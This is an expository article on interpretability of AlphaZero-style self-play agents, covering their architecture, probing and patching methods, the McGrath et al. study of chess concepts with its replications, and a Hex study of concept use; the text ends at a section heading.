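# Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Classical Games

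## Self-play agents, board games and the tools for looking inside a network

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and reward. The agent takes actions, each action is scored by how well it turned out, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions with good scores become more likely. Some of the method's best-known successes are in board games. The strongest agents trained this way play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) better than any human.

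It is hard to tell what such an agent has learned, because its knowledge is stored in a neural network, which consists of layers of arithmetic controlled by millions of unlabelled, adjustable numbers (weights). The network outputs a move without giving a reason. Interpretability research tries to recover all or part of the reason from the numbers inside the network and the moves it outputs. Classical games have become a popular setting for this research, partly because researchers can often check their answers.

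### The AlphaZero design

Most of the agents in this literature follow a design that the AI company DeepMind published in 2017, first for the Go program AlphaGo Zero. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero from random play without human games, whereas earlier versions of AlphaGo had started by imitating human experts. That December, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied a slightly more general recipe, called AlphaZero, to chess and shogi as well. Although the recipe carries over from game to game, each game needs its own trained network. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, for example, that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

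The design joins a network to a search. The network takes a position s and returns two things:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and v is a single number that estimates the outcome, from −1 for a loss to 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. The network's policy head computes p and its value head computes v, and both take their input from the same shared body. For chess, the network's input is a stack of 119 grids of 8×8 numbers. For each of the last eight positions, one grid marks the player's own knights with ones, another marks the opponent's rooks, and so on. A few extra grids encode castling rights and move counts.

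The body consists of residual layers. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, write the operation of layer l as

z(l) = ReLU( z(l−1) + g( z(l−1) ) )

where z(l−1) stands for the activations that come in, g for a correction that the layer computes from them, and ReLU for the step that replaces negative numbers with zero. So a residual layer copies its input and adds something to it. The practical reason for the copy, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains in a short account of AlphaGo Zero, is that it allows training signals to pass through a very deep network without fading away. For interpretability there is a side benefit. The layers all edit one running record of the position, so a fact that an early layer works out can still be there many layers later. In the chess network that McGrath and colleagues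 studied, the record has 256 channels of 8×8 numbers, which makes 16,384 activations after each of 20 layers.

The correction g comes from two convolutions, which each combine every square with its immediate neighbours. Information therefore travels at most two squares per layer and takes about nine layers to cross a 19×19 Go board. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, judged this reach too limited and gave the Go program KataGo additional layers that pool information from the whole board at once.

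The search is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), and it uses the network as its guide. During AlphaZero's training each move took 800 simulations. A simulation starts at the current position and walks down a tree of continuations, choosing at each step the move with the highest sum of two terms. One is the average value that earlier simulations found behind that move. The other is a bonus, which in KataGo's version is

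1.1 × p(move) × √(all visits so far) / (1 + visits to this move)

The bonus favours moves that have a high probability under the policy and few visits in the search. Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a position. A move with probability 0.5 and 60 visits gets a bonus of 0.090, and a move with probability 0.1 and 3 visits gets 0.275. The next simulation goes to the second move unless the first move's average value is higher by more than 0.185. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the result goes into the averages of all the moves along the path. At the end, the search returns π, the share of visits that each move received.

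These shares are usually a much better guide than p. Silver and colleagues measured the difference for the final AlphaGo Zero on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The program rated 5,185 with search, but the network alone, playing its most probable move, rated 3,055, a little below the AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. Most interpretability studies examine the network without the search, whereas "superhuman" describes the two combined.

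Training closes the loop. It begins with random weights. The agent plays games against itself, choosing every move by search, and stores for each position the visit shares π and the eventual result z. Gradient descent, a procedure that nudges all the weights in the direction that reduces an error, then lowers the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The sum runs over the moves a. The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result, the second penalises a policy that differs from the search's move probabilities, and the last is a small penalty on large weights θ. The updated network guides the search in the next games, which are slightly better, and the cycle repeats. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), DeepMind's summary for general readers, describes the program as becoming its own teacher.

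For example, suppose the network gives p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and v = 0.2 for a position with three legal moves. The search divides its 800 simulations into 160, 560 and 80, so π = (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), and the player to move goes on to win, so z = 1. The value term of the loss is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The policy term is 1.14, and it would drop to its minimum of 0.80 if p equalled π exactly. Training therefore raises v and moves probability from the first move to the second. The network learns to predict the search's move probabilities, without being told which move was right. Over many rounds, a single pass through the network comes to capture some of what the search needed hundreds of evaluations to find.

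AlphaZero's chess training took 700,000 steps and 44 million games, which it completed in nine hours with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the games. The trained agent then played 100 games against Stockfish, at the time a champion among conventional chess programs, and lost none, although it examined only 80 thousand positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues say AlphaZero makes up for the slower search by using its network to focus on promising lines. The network is therefore the natural place to look for AlphaZero's chess knowledge.

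### What games offer the researcher

Board games have exact rules, so a researcher can generate as many positions as an experiment needs, label each one with a short program, and remove a single piece to see what changes. These steps are much harder to do cleanly with a photograph or a paragraph of English.

Some positions also have provably correct answers, which can settle a disagreement between an agent and a human. Exhaustive calculation has produced tables that give the optimal move in chess endings with up to six pieces, and sometimes seven. In Hex, two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, and each tries to join two opposite edges of the board with an unbroken chain. The game cannot end in a draw, and the first player wins with perfect play, which programs can compute on small boards.

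Players have also spent centuries naming useful ideas, and programmers have turned many of these ideas into code. Stockfish's evaluation included separate terms for material, mobility, king safety, passed pawns and the bishop pair (having both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop). Each term is a function from a position to a number, which is how McGrath and colleagues define a concept.

A few Go terms are enough to follow the research. Players place stones on the intersections of a grid, and each tries to control more of the board than the opponent.

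- A **group** is a set of stones of one colour that connect along the lines of the grid. Diagonal contact does not count.
- A **liberty** is an empty point next to a group. A group that loses its last liberty comes off the board.
- **Atari** is the state of a group with one liberty left, which the opponent can capture on the next move.
- An **eye** is an empty point that a group surrounds. The opponent can fill it only as the very last liberty, so a group with two separate eyes is safe for good: neither eye can be last while the other is open.
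- **Ko** arises when one player captures a single stone and the other could immediately take back, restoring the earlier position. The rules forbid taking back at once, so players first make a threat elsewhere on the board and hope for an answer.

These agents are most interesting scientifically because they never saw a human game. Researchers had found human-like concepts in image classifiers and language models before, but those systems learn from human pictures, labels and text, and may have inherited the concepts from them. McGrath and colleagues chose AlphaZero to rule out that explanation, and *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) calls it an ideal independent test for the same reason. If AlphaZero has a concept of king safety, it learned the concept from the game. An experiment with AlphaGo Zero suggests that self-taught play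 does differ from human play. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same architecture on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day of training.

This approach is limited because researchers still choose which concepts to look for, and they mostly choose ones that humans have named.

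Access to trained networks used to be a problem too. McGrath and colleagues worked largely inside DeepMind and Google, and training AlphaZero is beyond most budgets. Three open projects now offer trained networks that anyone can download and examine. Leela Zero, which the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto started in 2017, follows the AlphaGo Zero paper, and Leela Chess Zero adapts Leela Zero to chess. KataGo, by David Wu, needs the least computation to train. Wu used about 27 graphics processors for 19 days to pass the strength of Facebook's earlier replication of AlphaZero, with roughly a fiftieth of the computation.

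### Representing a concept, using it, and choosing a move

"What has the agent learned?" can mean several things. One question is what the network *represents*, meaning whether some pattern in its activations tracks a fact about the position, such as a group being in atari. Another is what the agent *uses*, meaning whether that fact affects its play. A network can represent a fact that the agent doesn't use, because later layers may ignore what earlier layers have computed. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) give this as their reason for not relying on activations alone in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, a study of an AlphaZero-style agent for Hex. A chess player would also ask why the agent made a particular move. Someone may know that an agent generally takes king safety into account without knowing why it just moved a rook.

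Different tools suit different questions. One toy position will do for most of them. On a 5×5 Go board with columns A to E and rows 1 to 5, White has a stone on the centre point, C3. Black has stones on B3, C2 and C4. The white stone is in atari, and Black, to move, can capture it at D3. White also has stray stones in two corners, A5 and E1. Suppose a small network gives D3 a probability of 0.8. (This number and the ones that follow from it are invented.)

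### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A **probe** tests whether a concept can be read from the activations. For the concept "some white group is in atari", a researcher would generate thousands of 5×5 positions, label each one yes or no with a program, run the network on them and store the activations after some layer. A layer with four channels gives 100 numbers per position. The probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a probability of "yes". The researcher fits the weights on some positions and measures the accuracy on the others.

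Researchers deliberately keep probes this simple. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an overview of the field, gives the usual reason, which is that a weak classifier can't work out the concept by itself, so if it succeeds, the network must already have done so. Accuracy still means little without a comparison. McGrath and colleagues train the same kind of probe on the bare input to see what the network adds. Lovering and colleagues train one on boards whose cells they have scrambled in a fixed way, which preserves the information but destroys its meaning in Hex, and they report the difference in accuracy. Neither comparison shows that the agent uses the concept, and McGrath and colleagues state that probing measures correlation, not causation.

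A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that learns features from the activations without a predefined list of concepts. It converts the activations into a long list of features, nearly all zero for any given position, and reconstructs the original activations from that list. The 100 numbers of the toy layer might become 400 features, with about five active at a time. The researcher then looks at the boards on which a given feature, say feature 17, is strongest. If a white group is in atari on all of them, "white group in atari" is a plausible name for the feature.

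Labels given to features by inspection can be wrong, and the game's exact rules again help to check them. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), which applies close relatives of the sparse autoencoder to a chess network, first interprets each feature from the squares where it is most active. It then expresses that interpretation as a rule and counts how often the feature and the rule agree across positions. Three chess players also scored features for consistency without knowing which method had produced them.

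### Behavioural tests and activation patching

A **behavioural test** examines the network's moves, not its internals. It uses a position in which only a player who can apply the concept does well. Lovering and colleagues illustrate it on a small Hex board with the bridge, a pair of stones that share two empty neighbouring cells. If White fills one cell, Black can fill the other, so the stones are effectively connected. In the test position, Black's bridge is linked to both of Black's edges and a white chain reaches the bridge. White plays into one of the two shared cells. Black wins by filling the second and loses with any other move.

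Failing such a test shows that the agent couldn't use the concept even when the game depended on it. Passing is weaker evidence, because the agent may have found the move another way, such as through a general tendency to block chains that are about to win.

**Activation patching** can show which activations a move depends on by replacing them with activations from a second run. On the toy board, the second run uses the same position without the black stone on C4, so White's centre stone has two liberties and D3 no longer captures anything. In this run, the network gives D3 a probability of only 0.2. The researcher then reruns the original position but, after a chosen layer, overwrites the activations at one point of the board with those from the altered run. If overwriting C3 after the third layer lowers D3's probability from 0.8 to 0.2 and overwriting A5 doesn't change it, then the information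 that matters for the capture is at C3 at that depth.

Researchers usually report the change in log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), which here is a drop of about 2.8. Repeating this for every point and every layer produces a map of where the information goes. In the earliest layers, the effect has to be at or near C4, where the two boards differ. In later layers, it may move to the threatened stone or the capturing point. Patching takes more effort than probing, and the result depends on the choice of altered position, but it provides evidence about causes.

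### Attribution and the logit lens

**Attribution** scores each piece or square by its contribution to a particular move, and the resulting heat map is called a saliency map. The simplest method removes each stone in turn and measures how much the probability of the move drops. Removing the black stone on C4 lowers the probability of D3 from 0.8 to 0.2, so that stone scores 0.6. The white stone in the corner at E1 scores zero because removing it changes nothing. Other methods use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input.

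The maps are easy to read, but readers may perhaps trust them too much. Deleting a stone changes the whole position, so the probability of D3 may drop only because an unrelated move has become more attractive. McGrath and colleagues cite a finding about neural networks in general, that maps from a trained and an untrained network could look the same to the eye. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents* recommends using attribution to suggest hypotheses and then testing them by other means, which seems about right.

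The **logit lens** shows how the preference for a move builds up across layers. It feeds the activations after an intermediate layer directly into the policy head, skipping the remaining layers. This is possible because residual layers keep the activations the same shape from one layer to the next. On the toy board, some move next to the centre stone might rank first after layer one, with D3 overtaking it only after layer three.

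*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines a 15-layer Leela Chess Zero network. Like other newer Leela networks, it is a transformer, so every square can draw on every other square within a single layer. One puzzle had a forced mate in two that starts with a knight sacrifice. Early layers favoured greedy captures. By layer 9 the lens showed checks, and at layer 12 it showed a quiet rook move. The sacrifice appeared only in the final output. The policy head was never trained on intermediate activations, so these readings could be noise. To rule that out, Sandmann and colleagues ran a tournament between the policies from different layers, and policies from deeper layers won more.

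## AlphaZero learning chess: human concepts over the course of training

McGrath and colleagues studied whether AlphaZero learns human chess concepts by playing only against itself and, if so, when in training and at which layer they appear. The team included researchers from DeepMind and Google, as well as Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007. They posted the study in 2021 and published a revised version in the journal *PNAS* in 2022.

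The researchers retrained AlphaZero from random weights for a million steps, slightly longer than the original run, and saved checkpoints along the way. They examined only the network, so the probabilities below are the policy head's outputs before any search, and the full program might play a different move.

### From a concept to a score

Written as a formula, a concept is a function c of the position z₀. For the bishop pair, the function is

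c(z₀) = 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise

Other concepts return whole numbers, such as the difference in pawns, or continuous values, such as Stockfish's score for mobility. The team used the components of Stockfish 8's evaluation and wrote 116 more concepts. Some of these indicate whether the player is in check, has a pawn pinned to the king, or can capture the opponent's queen. The team chose Stockfish 8, already an old version, so that readers could compare the results with *Game Changer*, a 2019 book about AlphaZero's style by Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan.

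The positions came from 100,000 human games, drawn at random from the ChessBase archive. After removing duplicates, the team used up to 100,000 positions to train each probe, 30,000 to tune it and another 30,000 to test it. For yes/no concepts, they balanced the sets so that half the answers were yes, which left as few as 50,363 training positions for rare concepts.

Each probe reads the 16,384 activations z after one layer and computes

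g(z) = w·z + b for numerical concepts

g(z) = σ(w·z + b) for yes/no concepts

where w is a list of 16,384 weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training leaves the chess network alone and chooses w and b to minimise

(g(z) − c(z₀))² + λ|w|

averaged over the training positions. The first term is the squared error. In the second, |w| is the sum of the absolute sizes of the weights, and λ sets how heavily that sum counts. This penalty pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. Without it, a probe with 16,384 weights and 100,000 examples could fit a good many coincidences. With it, the probe has to get by on a small number of activations.

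The numerical concepts get an r² score on the test positions:

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

A probe scores 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it always guesses the average. For yes/no concepts the score is 2 × accuracy − 1, so random guessing also scores 0. If the bishop-pair probe got 27,000 of the 30,000 test positions right, its accuracy would be 0.9 and its score 0.8. The team trained a new probe for every concept, every layer and every checkpoint.

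A probe could score highly for reasons other than what the network had learned, so the team ran controls. Besides the probes on the raw input, they trained probes on the untrained network to measure how much random layers contribute just by mixing the input into thousands of new numbers. They also trained probes to predict random labels, and these scored zero everywhere, so the probes weren't simply memorising positions.

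The network can make information about the position easier to extract, but it can't create any, because every fact about the position is already in the input. Whether a rook gives check depends on the rook's square, the king's square and everything between them, and no weighted sum over single squares can express that combination. If a linear probe can read "in check" from layer 5 but not from the input, the layers in between have computed the combination. McGrath and colleagues connect this ease of extraction to predictive V-information, a formal measure of the information available to an observer with limited computing ability. For an observer limited to linear functions, it is proportional to r².

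### Reading a what-when-where plot

The team plotted each concept's scores in what they call a what-when-where plot. It is a surface above a grid of training steps (when) and layers (where), and its height is the probe's score for the concept (what). Two edges of the grid are baselines, because layer 0 is the raw input and step 0 is the untrained network. If the surface is low along both edges and high in the far corner, the network learned to compute the concept. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* reports that, on the bishop-pair plot, the concept is clearest very late in training, in the middle to late layers.

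In many of the plots, probe scores stay low at every layer until about step 32,000. After that, they rise steeply with depth and level off at around layer 10 of 20. The best probe for Stockfish's total score, which sums up its whole evaluation, was at layer 10 of the fully trained network. McGrath and colleagues could predict many human concepts accurately but not perfectly from the trained network's layers, even though nothing in AlphaZero's training rewarded agreement with human ideas.

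The plateau means that the network has mostly finished computing these concepts halfway through its layers. The remaining layers may be choosing a move or computing things outside the list of tested concepts. Probes for human concepts can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

Some concepts become harder to read from the network later in training or in later layers. The score for Stockfish's threats function rises during training, then falls as AlphaZero gets stronger. After about 100,000 steps, material becomes harder to read from the later layers. Imbalance, a Stockfish term that rewards particular combinations of pieces, can be read from early layers but not from the last one. The network may discard information it no longer needs, or store it in a form that a linear probe misses. In the case of threats, AlphaZero may also have learned a better concept of a threat than the one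 Stockfish's programmers wrote down.

### Signs of look-ahead

One concept is whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move. Detecting this requires looking one move ahead, at least implicitly, and the probe's score keeps rising through all the network's layers.

A second hint came from the 0.05% of test positions where the best probe for Stockfish's total score (layer 10, after a million training steps) made its largest errors. In 12 of these positions, the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange.

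Suppose Black has just taken White's queen with his own, and White can take back. Stockfish's evaluation function counts the pieces currently on the board, so it scores White as a queen down. This does no harm in a real game, because Stockfish's search plays out the captures before applying the evaluation function. AlphaZero's search has no such rule and may use the network to evaluate a position halfway through the exchange, so the network needs to account for the recapture in advance. If its activations already include the recapture, a probe trained to predict Stockfish's score from them will overestimate it in these positions.

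McGrath and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and their evidence for it comes from a dozen positions. Researchers later tested look-ahead directly by intervening on the activations of Leela Chess Zero.

### Which concepts go with the network's evaluation

To relate the concepts to the network's output, the team fitted a second kind of model, which skips the activations and predicts the value head's output v from the concepts:

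v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

Here c is a list of concept values, w holds one weight for each, and tanh squeezes the weighted sum into the range from −1 to 1, as the value head does. The researchers began with the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, using only positions in which at least one difference wasn't zero. Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives the piece's value in pawns. With invented numbers, if a pawn had a weight of 0.15 and a knight 0.45, the knight would be worth three pawns, and a player ahead by just a knight would get a predicted value of tanh(0.45), or about 0.42.

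Chess books for beginners assign 3 points to a knight or bishop, 5 to a rook and 9 to a queen. AlphaZero's implied piece values are meaningless at first but settle near these conventional values by about training step 128,000.

The team then replaced the piece counts with six broader Stockfish scores. In the untrained network, no weight differed reliably from zero. The weights for material and space (control of safe squares in the centre) were the first to differ, at step 2,000. Those for king safety, threats and mobility followed only after step 8,000 and didn't grow much until about step 32,000, when their what-when-where plots also begin to rise sharply. Imbalance had a small weight around that time, but it soon disappeared, which fits its absence from the last layer.

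This ties the concepts more closely to AlphaZero's evaluations, but it is still a regression, so a concept can have a large weight just because it correlates with whatever the value head actually uses.

### Openings, and a world champion's view

Human opening preferences have changed over the centuries as players' understanding of chess has developed, so the team compared them with the changes in AlphaZero's openings during training. They measured the variety of first moves in bits of entropy, where n bits corresponds to choosing evenly among 2ⁿ moves. The untrained network starts at 4.32 bits because it gives all 20 legal first moves equal probability. After a million training steps, it averages 2.86 bits, or about seven moves. In recorded human games, first moves instead became more varied. Between 1400 and 1800, nearly everyone advanced the king's pawn two squares (1. e4), which gives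 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, top-level play had reached 1.87 bits, or between three and four moves.

AlphaZero narrowed its choices while humans widened theirs. The comparison is a bit unfair because the human record consists mostly of games by relatively strong players, whereas AlphaZero's includes its time as a complete beginner. McGrath and colleagues make this point and say the reason for the difference is unclear. They also warn against reading much into the trained network's preference for opening with the queen's pawn (1. d4), since self-play games are quick and include deliberate randomness.

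The more interesting result comes from training AlphaZero several times with different random starts. In the Ruy Lopez, an old and very common opening, Black has two main third moves that many experts consider equally good: the knight move known as the Berlin defence, which Kramnik made popular at the top level, and a small pawn move, 3…a6. Two of the four training runs assigned the Berlin about 93% and 89% of the probability. The other two assigned it 5.5% and 7.7%, and gave the pawn move 89% and 86%. Some of what researchers find in a single trained network may therefore be an accident of that training run.

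The opening preferences also form very quickly. For the first 25,000 steps, the policy stays close to uniform. Black has 20 legal replies to 1. e4, so the four that advance the c-pawn or e-pawn by one or two squares start with a combined probability of 20%. By step 60,000 they have 80%. The value regression suggests that the network learns most of what material is worth between steps 10,000 and 30,000. The authors infer that the network naturally learns piece values first, then gains opening knowledge in a burst, then refines what it knows over hundreds of thousands of steps. They suggest that it needs concepts such as material and mobility before it can recognise a good opening. That is plausible, but the only evidence is that the two changes happen at about the same time, which could also result from a general jump in strength.

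Kramnik described how AlphaZero's play changed during training. The team took checkpoints from steps 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 of one run and had each play the next. Kramnik studied the games before seeing the other results.

- **16,000 against 32,000.** The later version won all 100 games. Kramnik found that the earlier one had only a crude idea of what pieces are worth and lost material in exchanges.
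- **32,000 against 64,000.** The later version won 79, drew 20 and lost one. The main difference was king safety: the earlier version underestimated attacks against it and overestimated its own.
- **64,000 against 128,000.** The later version won 52, drew 20 and lost 8, by the published tally, which leaves 20 of the 100 games unaccounted for. It was better at judging which attacks would work, and would accept a sacrificed piece, defend, and win with the extra material.

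Kramnik is only one expert, and a co-author. But the order in his comments (material, then king safety) matches the regression, and he reached it by a different method.

### Looking for patterns without a list of concepts

All of the probes start from concepts that people already had. As a first attempt to do without them, the team used non-negative matrix factorisation. The method suits this network because each layer ends with ReLU, so its activations are never negative. Put the 256 channel values of every square of every position into a large table Z, with one row per square. The method looks for two smaller tables with no negative entries whose product is close to the original:

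Z ≈ ΩF

Each row of F is a factor, meaning a pattern of channels that tend to be active together. Each entry of Ω is the strength of one factor on one square. Since no entry is negative, factors cannot cancel each other, which tends to split the activations into recognisable parts. A researcher can colour the squares of a board by the strength of one factor and try to work out what that factor responds to.

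The researchers could interpret several of the factors, but not most of those in the later layers. The what-when-where plots also give little information about these layers, so the study explained least about the part of the network closest to the choice of move.

### Repeating the study on other networks

DeepMind did not release the network, and McGrath and colleagues say that sharing it is technically infeasible. Nobody outside DeepMind could check the results on the original network, so other groups used substitutes.

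In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) trained one agent on a 4×5 board with 25,000 games of self-play and another on a 6×6 board with 200,000, and released the code and the trained agents. No archive of human games exists for such boards, so they took their positions from noisy games between checkpoints. This let them build balanced sets of half a million positions for each of four concepts: having more material, being in check, a threat of mate, and a threat to the opponent's queen.

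In the 4×5 agent, material appeared first, the queen threat at around iteration 30 of 100, and the mate threat at around iteration 50. Material also appears early in AlphaZero. In the 6×6 agent, however, material and mate threats were readable before any training. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the larger network and its residual connections, which the 4×5 agent lacks. Their explanation is plausible for material, because counting pieces is a weighted sum over the input and residual layers copy the input forward. The 6×6 result also shows why the comparison with an untrained network is necessary.

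In the 4×5 game, a probe could barely detect check from the agent's activations, although the agent had apparently mastered it. The game is small enough to solve completely, perfect play leads to a draw, and the agent drew almost all its games. Hammersborg and Strümke suspect that the balance of legal and illegal moves on such a small board makes the concept of check less necessary. Alternatively, the agent may store the concept in a non-linear form.

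Hammersborg and Strümke later returned to the full game in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2024), where they probed 12 checkpoints of a Leela Chess Zero network with nearly the same architecture as AlphaZero. They tested eight concepts and a set of random labels, and report that their plots were strikingly similar to the original AlphaZero ones. The network first learned to represent being in check, and soon afterwards threats to either queen. Concepts about pawns were stronger in the earlier layers. This is probably the best evidence that the AlphaZero findings weren't peculiar to one private network, although eight concepts are a small part of the original list.

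### What a probe score leaves open

McGrath and colleagues name several limits of their method, the first being that a concept a probe can read from the network may have no influence on the move. The study of AlphaZero in Hex addresses this problem directly. Hammersborg and Strümke give material as an example. Their agents represent it, and a human would use it to judge who is winning, but the probe can't confirm that the agents use it that way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, recommends that researchers use probes only to generate hypotheses, which they should then test with interventions.

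Probing results can also be confounded, because many properties of a position occur together in human games. For example, a player who can capture the opponent's queen is usually winning. A probe for "can capture the queen" might then score well by using the network's estimate of who is winning, even if the network had no separate representation of the capture. Testing the probe on random labels doesn't reveal this, because those labels are unrelated to everything in the position. Balancing the yes and no answers doesn't prevent it either, unless the researcher also balances the correlated properties.

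Testing a probe on positions where the usual associations are broken can expose a confounder. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, did this with Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start. They studied a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. They trained probes for six concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts, on ordinary positions and tested them on 240 expert-labelled Chess960 positions. Accuracy fell in every case, for example from 84% to 72% for knight outposts with their best type of probe.

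Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and doesn't understand the concepts, but their data don't support so strong a claim. They put the loss at 10–20%, but their table shows drops of between 1 and 12 percentage points. The probe, not the network, may have failed to transfer, since it had been fitted only to ordinary positions. Probes trained on Chess960 alone often did even worse, which is unsurprising with 40 positions per concept. The experiment does support the narrower warning that a probe's accuracy depends on the kind of positions used to train and test it. Lomasov and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped from 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18, so the fading of human concepts with depth isn't unique to AlphaZero.

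The last limit is that some concepts are subjective. Unlike the bishop pair, king safety has no agreed definition, and Stockfish's formula is the one its programmers found useful. If a probe fails to predict Stockfish's score, the network may not represent king safety, or it may represent a different and better version of it.

Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, give a good example of the second possibility. They studied Stockfish 14.1, which can evaluate a position with either the old hand-written formula or a small neural network called NNUE. The network scores positions but has no policy head. On 100,000 positions, a weighted sum of the hand-written concepts accounted for less than half of the variation in the network's scores. To see which concepts mattered, they estimated Shapley values by adding the concepts to the sum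 one at a time, in many different orders, and averaging how much each one improved r².

| Concept | Neural network | Hand-written formula |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable (lowers the score in endings that are hard to win) | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |

King safety seems to have almost no influence on the network's evaluation, and probes of its first hidden layer also found little trace of the concept. But when Pálsson and Björnsson inspected positions where the network and Stockfish's old formula disagreed about who was better, they found that the network evaluated attacks on the king more realistically. The formula tended to overestimate the danger whenever a rook or queen could attack immediately. The network had evidently learned a concept of king safety that differs from Stockfish's definition.

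The study is also relevant to the signs of look-ahead in AlphaZero. The NNUE network recognised forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote, which the old formula could detect only with the help of search. The network was never trained to choose moves, so this kind of tactical foresight can develop without policy training.

### From correlation to intervention

Later work has gone after the causal evidence that the AlphaZero study lacked. Sandmann and colleagues took the same Stockfish 8 concepts to Leela Chess Zero, but instead of asking whether a layer contains a concept, they asked whether the layer's preferred moves promote it. For a concept c, they compute

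Σ π(m) × (c after move m − c before it)

where the sum runs over all legal moves and π(m) is the probability that the logit lens gives to move m at that layer. A positive result for king safety means that the layer favours moves that make the king safer. Early and middle layers leaned towards aggressive moves, and late layers towards safe ones.

They then altered the activations at layer 13 to weaken the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and the share of chess puzzles it solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Random changes of the same size had much less effect. Puzzles are designed to reward bold moves, so the network wouldn't necessarily play better in general. But the result does show that something close to a human concept affects which move the network picks, which probe scores alone couldn't have shown. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that Stockfish's formulas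 are still only stand-ins for human concepts here.

Other researchers have tried to look beyond the list of human concepts. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* uses sparse features to do what matrix factorisation was meant to do, and checks them with interventions. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* looks for ideas in the network that human players don't yet have.

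## AlphaZero in Hex: encoding a concept and using it

The chess probes measured what AlphaZero's network encodes, but not whether the agent uses it. Lovering and colleagues tested both in Hex. For each of nine concepts, they trained probes on the network's activations and built positions that only a player who can apply the concept should win. They tracked both measures as the agent trained.

### Hex, the bridge and eight other concepts

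The Danish mathematician Piet Hein invented Hex in 1942. The board is a rhombus, and stones never move or leave it. Black moves first and has to connect top to bottom, while White has to connect left to right. The game can't end in a draw, so the only way to block the opponent completely is to connect one's own edges.

The bridge is the simplest of the nine concepts, and it fits on a 3×3 board with columns A to C and rows 1 to 3. Each row sits half a cell to the right of the row above, so B1 and A3 both touch A2 and B2. Black's stones on B1 and A3 don't touch each other, but they share those two empty neighbours, which makes them a bridge. White has a stone on C2 and now plays B2, threatening to complete the middle row. Black answers at A2, which completes a chain from top to bottom. If Black plays anywhere else, White takes A2 and wins.

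Six more concepts help the player who has them. The crescent, the trapezoid and the span are larger patterns that guarantee a connection in the same way, and edge templates guarantee one between a stone and the edge of the board. The other two concern ladders, in which an attacker keeps threatening to reach an edge and the defender keeps blocking. In a bottleneck, the defender stops the attacker and builds a winning chain out of the blocking stones. In an escape, the attacker already has a stone in the ladder's path, which lets them get past the defender.

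The remaining two concepts, dead and captured cells, describe places where a player shouldn't bother to move. A cell is dead if filling it with either colour can't affect the result. For example, an empty cell is dead if four consecutive neighbours are black. Those four stones are already connected, and the other two neighbours touch each other, so neither player needs the cell to complete a chain. A pair of empty cells is captured by Black if Black can answer a white stone in either cell by filling the other, leaving White's stone dead.

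### The agent

For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 Hex agents to measure how playing strength grows with computation, and published them with their checkpoints. Lovering and colleagues mainly studied one of these agents, trained for the 9×9 board, at 20 checkpoints. Its network has eight layers of 512 neurons, and its search examines 64 nodes per move, compared with the 800 simulations AlphaZero used in training. The fastest of Jones's 9×9 agents reached nearly perfect play in about three hours on a single graphics card, so other groups can repeat the study without large computing resources.

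A board of this size also allows an exact check on the agent's strength, because an older program, MoHex, plays it perfectly. Lovering and colleagues report that their agent wins 92% of its games as Black against MoHex. A perfect player would win every game as Black, because the first player can force a win and Jones left out the swap rule, which human players use to cancel that advantage. The agent is therefore very strong but makes some mistakes.

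The network even had to learn the shape of the board. It represents each cell with a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers compared the similarities between embeddings with the real distances between cells, and the two did not match until about halfway through training.

### Selectivity

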